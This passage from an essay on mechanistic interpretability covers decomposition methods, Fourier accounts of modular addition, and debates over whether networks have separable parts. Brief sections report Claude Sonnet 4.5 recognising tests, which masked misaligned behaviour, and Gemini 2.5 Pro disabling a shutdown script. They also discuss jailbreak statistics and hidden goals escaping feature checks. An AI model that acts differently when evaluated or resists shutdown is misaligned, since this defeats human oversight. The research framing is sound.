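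The strictest requirement is that the output must stay almost the same when someone removes any combination of the unnecessary pieces, completely or partly. For two pieces, this has the following consequences:

| | Remove one | Remove both | Pieces that count as necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | Behaviour lost | One of the two |
| Both are necessary | Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | Both |
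| Their effects cancel | Output changes | No change | Both |

The method therefore has to list at least one of two parts that can substitute for each other, whereas separate tests would dismiss both as unnecessary. It doesn't have to list both, so an explanation that meets the requirement can still leave out a backup.

With C pieces there are 2^C subsets, and partial removals add infinitely many more possibilities. Stochastic parameter decomposition, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, tests random removals. VPD also tests random removals, and it searches for the most damaging removal. The search starts with an amount to remove from each unnecessary piece and repeatedly adjusts these amounts in the direction that increases the error.

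Random tests can miss serious problems. Suppose 100 pieces of a network are thought to be unnecessary. Half of them each raise a score by 1 and the other half each lower it by 1, so their effects cancel. Multiplying each piece by its own random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by about 3, but removing only the 50 pieces that lower the score raises it by 50.

However, a decomposition like this might be reasonable. If a network stores many circuits in superposition, the circuits it isn't using can each add a little noise that mostly cancels. An unrestricted search could always remove the noise in one direction, leaving the rest uncancelled. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so it has to find faults that affect many texts and can't exploit the accidental noise in one.

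### Adding up explanations of single inputs

The strict requirement also matters for explaining more than one input. Suppose one sentence needs pieces 1, 2 and 3, and another needs pieces 3, 4 and 5. A model with only pieces 1 to 5 should then give the right output for both. Pieces 4 and 5 are unnecessary for the first sentence, but the requirement permits keeping them while removing everything else. The same applies to pieces 1 and 2 for the second sentence. In principle, researchers could keep adding inputs until they had explained a whole task, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

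Without the requirement, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, chosen so that this piece alone reproduces the model's output on that text. One more piece could make the total equal to the original weights. Each text would then need only one piece, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model. It fails the strict test because keeping the pieces for other texts would change the output.

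Even if the test succeeds, adding up explanations in this way only shows which pieces are enough for a set of inputs. Someone still has to find the rule for how the pieces work together.

### What the method found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained, with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that translate between tokens and the residual stream. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, 9,972 ended up in use. Processing a token requires 205 of these on average, or 2.1%.

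They then measured how well the model predicts text with different pieces present. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

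Keeping only the necessary pieces lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 20% of its original value. Adding back random amounts of the other pieces improves the predictions, so the "unnecessary" pieces still do something useful.

Searching for damaging removals revealed more serious effects. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 if two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

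| Steps in the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A value of 0.83 roughly means the altered model typically gives a token less than half its original probability, and 25 means the predictions are useless. The decomposition therefore doesn't meet the strict requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know whether it is robust enough for explanations to add up, or how much robustness that would take. They suggest considering only the removals that people would realistically make when they study or edit a model. This restriction is sensible for a particular edit, but it gives less support to claims about every possible input.

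The number of pieces in use seems to reflect the network, not just the settings. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use each time, by a somewhat different count. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. However, VPD runs from different random starting points gave only partly similar pieces, which matters for whether the pieces are real.

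### Six pieces or 150

The explanation of a single prediction depends heavily on the search method. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. One search required only that the chosen pieces produce "her" by themselves, and six were enough. Four carry the information that the princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and suggest that a pronoun will follow.

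The probability of "her" rises to 0.895 with just these six pieces, and to 0.969 when random amounts of the others are included. The explanation looks complete in both tests, but the most damaging removals that the search found lower the probability to less than 0.0005. When the researchers required the explanation to withstand such removals, they needed 150 pieces. The six pieces favour "her" but do not suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else.

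The explanation for "The prince lost" has 160 pieces, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the princess explanation. This overlap is encouraging for combining explanations. But the search still lowered the probability of "his" from 0.512 to 0.383, so even the longer explanation was incomplete.

The bracket example shows that the effect of an ablation also depends on which other parts of the model are present. Removing the output pieces of one attention layer at the last token lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015 in the original model. In a simplified model with only the pieces that the explanation counts as necessary, the same removal leaves the probability at almost 1. Someone who tested only the simplified model would conclude that this attention layer didn't matter.

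Choosing different parts sometimes reduces the problem. In the second of the model's four layers, several attention heads attend to the previous token, so removing one head could leave much of this behaviour intact. The query weights help determine where heads attend, and a single piece of them, identified using VPD, spans all of these heads. Removing that piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. The heads had looked like substitutes partly because each contains part of the same mechanism.

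Combining parts can also cause errors that separate tests don't reveal. Bushnaq and colleagues separately trained transcoders to replace each of the model's four layers of ordinary neurons. Replacing one layer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, but replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Transcoders trained together raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations altered by earlier replacements. With VPD, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 however the researchers combined the replacements. The best transcoders were more accurate under the conditions they were trained for, but VPD was much less sensitive to changes in those conditions.

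### Which pieces interact

An explanation with 150 pieces contains 11,175 pairs, so it matters how many of them interact. Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the weights that lead into the ordinary neurons, where the contributions of different pieces meet before a nonlinear step. For every two pieces c and d, they calculated

I(c,d) = [Σᵢ |Uᵢc| |Uᵢd| / Σᵢ Uᵢc²] × [Σₜ |g_c a_c| |g_d a_d| / Σₜ (g_c a_c)²]

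The first sum runs over neurons i and the second over tokens t. Uᵢc is the strength with which piece c writes to neuron i, a_c is its activation at a token, and g_c is how necessary it is there. The first bracket therefore measures whether the pieces write to the same neurons, and the second whether they are active and necessary at the same time. (The published formula has g_c in place of g_d, apparently a misprint.)

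For example, suppose c writes to three neurons with strengths 2, 1 and 0, and d writes to them with strengths 0, 1 and 3. The first bracket is 1/5 = 0.2. If the values of g × a at three tokens are 1, 1 and 0 for c, and 0, 2 and 1 for d, the second bracket is 2/2 = 1. So I(c,d) is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while I(d,c) is 1/10 × 2/5 = 0.04. The matrix isn't symmetric because each row compares the other pieces with the strength of one piece, whose value for itself is always 1.

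In the first layer, most entries are much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones connect pieces from the same group, and many others come from a few pieces that interact with almost everything. The pattern resembles Simon's table of heat flow, with strong links in blocks along the diagonal and a few exceptions like his consumers. Because these exceptions connect the groups, Refaeli and colleagues' method of merging everything that interacts would put nearly all the pieces into one large group.

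The blocks also partly result from how the pieces were grouped. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped pieces that are often necessary at the same tokens, and the second bracket of their formula measures nearly the same thing, so large values within groups are less surprising than they look. The second layer has many more strong entries than the others, and the researchers think this may be a sign that the decomposition went wrong there.

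They also give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. Suppose the same layer contains one circuit for finding the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and another for counting months. If the two interfered, the model could get both answers wrong, so training should discourage interactions between them. This is plausible for circuits that are active together, but training discourages interactions only weakly between circuits that rarely are. The experiments on superposition showed that a network may store more features by allowing some interference between them. The argument also doesn't apply to pieces of the same circuit, which may have to interact for the circuit to work.

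The researchers suspect that VPD itself favours pieces with few interactions, because pieces that interact a lot are hard to remove in arbitrary combinations. If so, the matrix partly reflects this bias in the method.

The matrix also doesn't measure interactions as defined earlier. Two pieces can write strongly to the same neuron and still have additive effects, as with ReLU(a + b) when a and b are both positive. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and point out that it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output. They also raise the question of whether people can understand the nonlinear interactions well enough to reverse engineer a network, but write that they "cannot provide a real answer to it yet".

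## Can a densely interacting network be understood anyway?

Bushnaq and colleagues left open whether people can make sense of the nonlinear interactions inside a network. People can understand some functions however many interactions they contain, and parity is the extreme case. The parity of 20 switches is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. That sentence defines the function completely, yet in AND terms the function has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 nonzero terms, one for every non-empty group of switches. The coefficient of the term for all 20 together is −524,288, although the output never exceeds 1. In Fourier terms, also known as parity terms, the same function has only a constant of ½ and one other term.

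Nobody could arrive at that sentence by studying the switches separately. Someone who knows the positions of 19 switches still knows nothing about the output, because the last switch determines it.

The function (w·x)² multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and squares the total. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 and all three inputs set to 1, it gives 6² = 36. The inputs separately contribute 1, 4 and 9 to the 36, and the interactions between pairs contribute 4, 6 and 12. If no weight is zero, every pair interacts, so 1,000 inputs have 499,500 pairwise interactions. The 1,000 weights determine all of these interactions. The function has a short description because the inputs affect the output only through one number, their weighted sum.

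A densely connected network can have a similar hidden order. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) simulates a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose activity always stays within six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. A table of the network's connections has 25 million entries, but they follow a pattern that makes it possible to reconstruct the whole table from 60,000 numbers.

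These examples show that a densely interacting system can have a short description, but most don't. There are 2^1,048,576 yes/no functions of 20 switches, and fewer than 2^1,001 of them can be described in 1,000 bits or less, so a function picked at random almost certainly has no description that short. Whether a trained network has a short description depends on what training does to it.

### A network that adds on a clock

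The most thoroughly studied case is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock p is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this and worked out its method from the weights. The weights look dense, but they become sparse after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a row of numbers as a sum of waves. If a row of 59 weights follows a single wave, nearly all 59 may be nonzero, but its Fourier transform has only two nonzero terms, a cosine and a sine.

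The network represents each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a dial. It does this at several frequencies, where frequency k means that the hand moves k hours for every step of one. To score a possible answer c, it adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over its frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 if c is the right answer. For 9 + 5 on a clock, frequencies 1 and 5 give these scores:

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
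|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Frequency 1 alone barely separates 2 from 3. With both frequencies, no wrong answer scores above 1.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives explicit weights with which a two-layer ReLU network can do the task. Each neuron has one weight for every value of a, one for every value of b and one for every possible answer, which makes 177 weights if p is 59. Three numbers determine them all, a frequency w and two phases φ₁ and φ₂, which say where the waves start:

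- weight from a: cos(2πwa/p + φ₁)
- weight from b: cos(2πwb/p + φ₂)
- weight to answer c: cos(2πwc/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

On average over random phases, a neuron adds about 0.135 × cos(2πw(a + b − c)/p) to the score of c, and this amount is largest when c is the correct answer. A single neuron's contribution can be far from this average, but the deviations cancel as the number of neurons grows, and the probability of a correct prediction approaches 1.

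Nanda and colleagues modelled the first layer's neurons as already containing products of a wave in a and a wave in b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) corrected this account, finding that each of these neurons receives a sum of the two waves. A sum has zero interaction, so a and b start to interact only when the neuron applies its ReLU.

Another correction concerns how many methods transformers learn. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that slightly different transformers learn different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock adds the two angles, so the hours 1 and 3 give a point at 4. The Pizza adds the two points as arrows from the centre, which gives an arrow towards 2, halfway between them, and later steps work out the answer from that. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken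 and colleagues grouped the neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In both kinds of transformer, including the trained models published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the disc that adding arrows produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

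The Clock and the Pizza could easily be mistaken for each other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formulas for each explain 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other. A short description can therefore fit a dense network well and still be wrong about how the network works.

The main finding has held up. The weights and internal states of a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, also became sparse in Fourier terms. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that the expected waves in a + b fitted that network's last layer with an error below 1%.

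A network doesn't necessarily have this structure from the start. Networks trained on modular addition often memorise their training examples first and begin to solve new ones much later and quite suddenly, which researchers call grokking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how measurements based on the finished algorithm show that algorithm growing gradually while the network still fails on new sums. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the network's internal complexity typically falls during the change, by measures such as the length of the shortest description. So a network can lack a short description at first and acquire one later while training on the same examples, and you couldn't tell which stage it had reached by glancing at its dense weights.

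### Do better parts rescue the argument?

A defender of the argument can reply that the interactions seemed dense only because the analysis started from the wrong components, and that researchers understood these cases by finding better ones. For the square, the better component is the weighted sum. For modular addition, the better components are the frequencies, whose contributions to each score add up.

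This is a good reply for modular addition. Neurons with the same frequency have to be studied together, but different frequencies combine by addition, which is close to Simon's picture of strong links inside each subsystem and weak ones between them. The claim could have been false, since the frequencies might have interacted strongly in the scores. Researchers can test it by removing frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* did this, with a control that removed the same number of frequencies at random, and found that networks depended on their leading frequencies.

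The reply works less well for parity, where the only "better part" is the whole function. A defender could go through the switches in order, keeping track of whether the number of "on" switches so far is odd. Each step can then be checked easily without knowing the earlier ones, as in Dijkstra's remainder program. This is local reasoning, but the switches still have no separate effects, because flipping one reverses the effect of each of the others.

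If a "part" can be anything that appears in a successful explanation, then every network that people understand has parts. The argument is then true by definition and gives no reason to expect anything about the next network. To avoid this, its defenders have to define "part" in advance, for example by requiring that there be several parts and that the interactions between them be small. The claim can then be wrong, and parity shows that it is wrong about functions in general. It may still be right about the networks Olah was writing about, which do thousands of unrelated things and which nobody expects to summarise in one sentence.

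### Explaining how the network was made

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for the explanation in the code that defines a network and how it learns. They point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the objective (the quantity that training improves) and the learning rule that changes the weights. People understand this code and teach it to students, but nobody can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

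Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone will find a compact description of a trained network's weights, because most of the information in them comes from a world that is hard to summarise. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows such a short list of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that even reasonable games of Go number about 10^1600, so knowing enough to rule out half of them would still leave about 5 × 10^1599. Recognising objects also relies on facts that no general principle implies, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

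This is a strong reason to doubt that a large network has a short description, but only a weak reason to doubt that it has separable parts. Nobody can compress a telephone directory into a page, yet anyone can look up one entry without reading the others. Parity, by contrast, has a short description, but the effect of each input depends on all the others. A network might store its knowledge of balloons like a directory entry, in which case its parts would be readable but very numerous.

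The training recipe is most useful for predicting what would happen if someone changed it. Lillicrap and Kording say that people who want to modify a system gain far more from knowing its architecture, objective and learning rule than from having its weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* gives a small example. It compares learning rules for modular addition, and one network spread its computation over more frequencies than the reference network did.

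The recipe explains much less about one particular network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with, so running the same code twice can produce different sets of frequencies. Someone who also has the starting weights and the data can reproduce the network exactly, but only by training it again. The recipe doesn't show where to intervene in the finished network, why it made a certain mistake, or what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

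Decompositionists can also point out that researchers had the training code for modular addition but discovered the waves only by studying the weights. Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that a good description of a trained network would let people write the network directly, without training. The cosine formulas meet that standard for modular addition. Nobody has come close to meeting it for Go or object recognition, and Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone ever will.

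### Statistics instead of parts

Physicists can predict how a gas behaves without following its molecules. The molecules collide constantly, so each one's motion depends on the others, but temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. Averages over many components can be very stable. If 10,000 quantities vary independently and each typically differs from its mean by 1, their average typically differs from its mean by only 0.01. An explanation based on such averages doesn't require separate accounts of the components, much like the network explanations in neuroscience that Silberstein and Chemero defended.

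Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues propose a similar science of neural networks in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They collect regularities such as scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. They call the future theory "learning mechanics" and want it to predict averages accurately, even if it can't give strict worst-case bounds.

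Lillicrap and Kording had already warned against this analogy in neuroscience. The atoms of a gas are alike and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Statistical physics can ignore individual atoms because exchanging two of them changes nothing. In a trained network, exchanging two neurons but not their connections usually changes the output, because training has given them different roles.

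The objection is convincing against a statistical account of how a network answers a particular question. It is weaker against learning mechanics, which is about training and overall performance. Simon and colleagues say the theory shouldn't try to describe everything and will probably fail for small or specially constructed networks. They expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology. So decompositionists don't have to reject learning mechanics, though they can say it doesn't answer their question.

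PIRAMID, a research division that the organisation Principles of Intelligence announced in July 2026, wants to bring statistics closer to mechanisms. According to *Introducing PIRAMID*, its theory group assumes that a trained network's exact state is too irregular to reason about, while a single figure for its error hides the structure that matters, so the group looks for statistics between these two levels of detail. PIRAMID considers complete reverse engineering neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping advanced AI under control, but still a useful stand-in for the transparency it wants. The approach is mostly a plan until PIRAMID shows that a statistic derived from theory can predict a change in what a real network can do. In July it hoped to show this within a few months.

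Statistics can answer questions such as how the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, grows with the number of attempts. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a report on a workshop that the same organisation held in April 2026, mentions a talk on work that derives this growth using a spin glass, a physical model of many magnets with conflicting influences on one another. For example, if every attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 1%, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. A company could use such a law to limit how often someone may try, but it wouldn't learn which prompt will succeed or what to repair.

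The workshop's organisers hope that statistical physics will eventually provide high-confidence guarantees about a model's capabilities and failures. Such guarantees would be useful, but weaker than Olah's "a model will never lie". A model that fails once in a million answers still fails about a thousand times in a billion, and a failure rate estimated from ordinary conversations may not hold for inputs designed to cause failures.

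### Reading whole representations

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, want researchers to study AI models from the top down. They compare the models to complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce a large model's behaviour to a paragraph, because its weights take up terabytes. If someone could, the model could presumably have been much smaller.

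Few decompositionists promise an explanation that fits in a paragraph, and Olah compares the task to reverse engineering a huge program. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a better point when they argue that a summary keeps the main patterns but loses the unusual cases, where models are often dangerous. They also cite disappointing results. In 2023, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla uses for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

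As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. A common method is to record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, average each group, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. If the honest average is (3, 1) and the dishonest average is (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1). Researchers can check how far new activations point in this direction to detect dishonesty, or add it to the activations to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have also made models forget dangerous knowledge and resist attacks better.

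The approach is designed for steering, and it can help with diagnosis when researchers already know what they are looking for. They can use it without knowing how the model computes honesty, but they don't learn why the direction works, what else it changes, or whether it will mean the same thing on an unfamiliar input. The objection about exceptions applies even more strongly here, because one direction is a much shorter summary than a circuit.

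Representation engineering still relies on parts. A direction in activation space is a component in the same sense as the features that decompositionists look for. If its effect depended heavily on everything else in the model, adding it to the activations would make the model more honest in one conversation and do something unrelated in the next. Representation engineers therefore need only a few reasonably separable directions, and don't have to account for the rest of the network.

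*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* answers the charge that the field is reductionist. It argues that biologists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, that none of these levels is the only real one, and that interpretability therefore doesn't have to begin with neurons. The weather example fits this reply better than it fits the criticism. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their computer models divide the atmosphere into boxes that exchange air and heat with their neighbours. However, the boxes interact strongly, and nobody forecasts a storm by studying one box at a time. So the reply defends looking for mechanisms at a higher level, but it doesn't show that the parts at that level can be analysed separately.

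Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that single components are less informative than how they are organised. The experiments on self-repair support only a cautious version of this inference, since researchers could trace some of the compensation to particular heads and neurons.

### Settling for partial understanding

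Nanda, whose work on modular addition is one of the best examples of complete reverse engineering, no longer expects it to succeed on the largest models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarises him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Later that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved to problems where an incomplete understanding is already useful. The team measures progress towards a larger goal with proxy tasks that researchers can carry out on today's models.

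Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become good at noticing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the 0% result was misleading, even though the researchers didn't know how the model recognised a test. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better than this simple method.

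The team could sometimes diagnose a behaviour without looking inside the model. While working through maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is a good diagnosis of one behaviour, but it gives no assurance about other situations.

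The team still considers separable parts, in the form of sparse autoencoder features, useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. But it had also predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false. That counts against the hope that such features keep their meaning in every context, as premise 6 requires.

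*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an exchange from 2023, shows why partial explanations may not be enough for safety. One participant estimated that an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, is no better than a description of the weaker GPT-3.5. Whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous could be in the missing 2%. The participants thought that replacing induction heads with code for exact induction would recover only 10 to 20% of what those heads contribute. Another participant replied that GPT-4's advantage probably comes from a few crucial places, so researchers could concentrate on those. This is reasonable if researchers can identify those places, but a safety guarantee also has to cover any they miss.

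*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply by a member of the OpenAI team that trained the sparse transformers, defends the larger goal. It argues by analogy that a programmer who makes a faulty program print a few values learns a little each time, while one who uses a debugger may discover wrong assumptions that nobody had thought to test. It adds that someone who doesn't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future AI may differ a great deal from current models. As a sign of progress, the essay compares the sizes of circuits. The 2022 circuit for completing sentences with names contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while sparse circuits for tasks of similar difficulty need about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison favours the sparse circuits because the team trained those models to be simple,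 which the author admits makes the results harder to compare. The essay also concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available.

Some critics worry that pragmatic research will stop producing understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that when researchers have to compete with methods that don't use a model's internals, only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it explains anything. In the Gemini case, for example, reading the model's reasoning was the right choice for the problem, but researchers learned nothing about the network from it.

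Ambitious research also struggles to provide guarantees. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that even a narrow question about a model can't be answered with certainty until someone has ruled out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would invalidate the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer. Separable parts would solve this problem if they allowed local reasoning. Steering doesn't solve it, because a direction that works on every example tested may still fail when another part of the network becomes active.

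## Does needing separable parts show that they exist?

Even if people need separable parts to understand a large network, it doesn't follow that any network has them. The thief in Simon's example can open the safe in a reasonable time only if the dials click, but if the safe isn't defective, they won't click, even though he needs them to. To conclude that a network has separable parts, someone would have to add the premise that people can understand it, which is in doubt. Without that premise, the argument shows only that either the network has such parts or nobody will understand it.

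Olah doesn't make the invalid inference from needing separable parts to their existence. He claims that we need them, and when he discusses how networks might store features, he asks the reader to "assume for a moment" that networks work with independent features. The need for parts is still a good reason to look for them, and Bechtel and Richardson recommend decomposition in this spirit. But an argument that the parts exist requires a further premise about networks themselves.

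### Reasons to expect separable parts

One possible premise is that the world consists of separable factors, so a network that models the world well will have a part for each. Olah gives the example of word embeddings, which might have separate directions for singular or plural, male or female, and large or small. But the structure of a task doesn't determine how a network divides into parts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track the parity of a sequence with 100% accuracy. The researchers replaced the activations of a group of neurons with those from another input, and looked for the smallest group that carried over the other input's parity more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two neurons, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

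Another possible premise is that training favours reusable pieces. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning is that networks generalise because they share computation between cases. For example, a network that has to recognise every combination of three colours and three shapes could learn six detectors and combine them, instead of learning nine separate ones. This is a good reason to expect reuse, but a reused piece may not be separable. Two tasks could use the same neuron in different ways, so its effect would depend on which task the network is doing.

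Olah also suggests why the parts might be single neurons. Computer processors operate on bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. Activation functions such as ReLU operate on single neurons, which may likewise encourage a network to store one feature per neuron. He admits that many neurons don't fit this pattern. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from a range of studies that the units of the architecture are often the wrong parts. Neurons in both brains and artificial networks respond to several unrelated features, and so do attention heads. Some representations seem to span several layers, while experiments that edit single layers suggest that a whole layer is too coarse a unit. These findings are evidence against treating neurons, attention heads or layers as the separable parts, but they don't settle whether a network has other parts that are separable.

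Finding separable parts would be the most direct evidence that they exist. Researchers have found many directions that detect or steer a particular concept. Sharkey and colleagues accept these as support for the weak claim that networks represent some concepts as directions, but report that the strong claim, that networks represent all concepts this way, is false for some models. Existing tools also miss a lot. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation. Other researchers could predict much of a sparse autoencoder's error from the original activations with a linear formula, so the error isn't just random noise. The successes are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to study and publish parts they understand.

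### Smith's case against a complete list of features

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, criticises the belief that a long enough list of features would describe a network completely. He splits this belief into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that directions in activation space are enough to describe everything a network computes. The second is that each direction stands for a single concept that people can understand.

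His first objection is that concepts don't come in natural units. "Dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog". A network may also need variables that stand for nothing in its input or output. For example, a program with a loop often has a variable that counts the repetitions. The counter has a clear function, but that function would be hard to work out by looking only at the inputs on which the count is high.

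A feature's meaning may also depend on how the network uses it. Smith found sparse autoencoder features in small language models that, in the circuit he was studying, showed whether a noun was singular or plural. But many of these features seemed to have a narrower role in the texts that activated them most. This is a problem for premise 6, which requires each component to have a meaning that doesn't depend on the others.

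Smith takes his last objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program might prefer one move to another because it has searched 200 moves ahead, although no part of the program represents why the move is better. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce but has no representation of that goal. If an AI system's goals were tacit in this way, someone who checked every feature for dangerous goals could miss them.

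The chess example is a stronger objection to lists of concepts than to separable parts. A search program has variables for the current position and the best score so far, and a programmer can understand these variables and the rule that connects them. A network could likewise have separable parts without having one for everything it knows. In a later review of his essay, Smith says researchers should use a part's function to understand what it represents, not the other way round, which is compatible with a network having such parts.

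Readers of the essay replied with arguments on both sides. One gave a reason to expect directions wherever a layer has to make a yes/no decision. For example, if the decision is whether 2a + b is greater than 3, only movement along (2, 1) matters, because moving along (1, −2) leaves 2a + b unchanged. The commenter called the argument loose and said it was no guarantee. Smith answered that the question is empirical, and that the best reason to believe in directions is the number of robust examples people have found.

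Another exchange concerned how to test the strong hypothesis. If researchers fail to understand a network's features, the hypothesis may be false, or it may be true of features that people can't understand. Smith replied that a mechanism with a clear function that doesn't reduce to operations on single directions would count against it, and he cited evidence that some features need more than one dimension. He noted that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, which is the same problem as letting "part" mean anything that appears in a successful explanation. One commenter thought that a transformer's layers of ordinary neurons were already a counterexample. Smith said that *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested a way to describe these layers approximately in terms of directions, but that the field should have been more suspicious of it.

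In his review, Smith says that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title. He asks how a feature for a concept could understand the concept, if activating that feature is supposed to explain how the network understands it. This objection is convincing against anyone who thinks that "it has an Arabic feature" explains how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might respond only to the alphabet, or also to grammar, and we can tell which only by examining the computation that leads to it. But in Olah's account, the weights that connect the feature to earlier features are supposed to explain how the network computes it.

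### Defining features as the independent units

The definition of a feature matters for all of these arguments. Olah finds the usual definition unsatisfactory because it requires a feature to be a meaningful property of the input, which rules out features that people don't understand. Some researchers instead count any function of the input as a feature, which makes an arbitrary mixture such as a "car and cat detector" as much a feature as a car detector. Olah prefers to define features as whatever "independent units" a representation can be divided into.

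This definition assumes that such units exist. A description can be clear even if nothing fits it, as with "the largest prime number". If a network's activations don't divide into independent units, then by Olah's definition the network has no features. Anyone who adopts the definition and then takes for granted that networks have features has assumed what the argument needed to establish. Olah admits that the definition is fuzzy and doesn't use it to prove that features exist.

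The definition also has no rule for choosing between different ways of dividing a representation. The activation (3, 1) is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it is also 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Requiring the units to vary independently in the data can narrow the choice, but not always to one pair. For example, if two independent quantities follow the same normal distribution, their sum and difference are also independent.

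### Many explanations of one network

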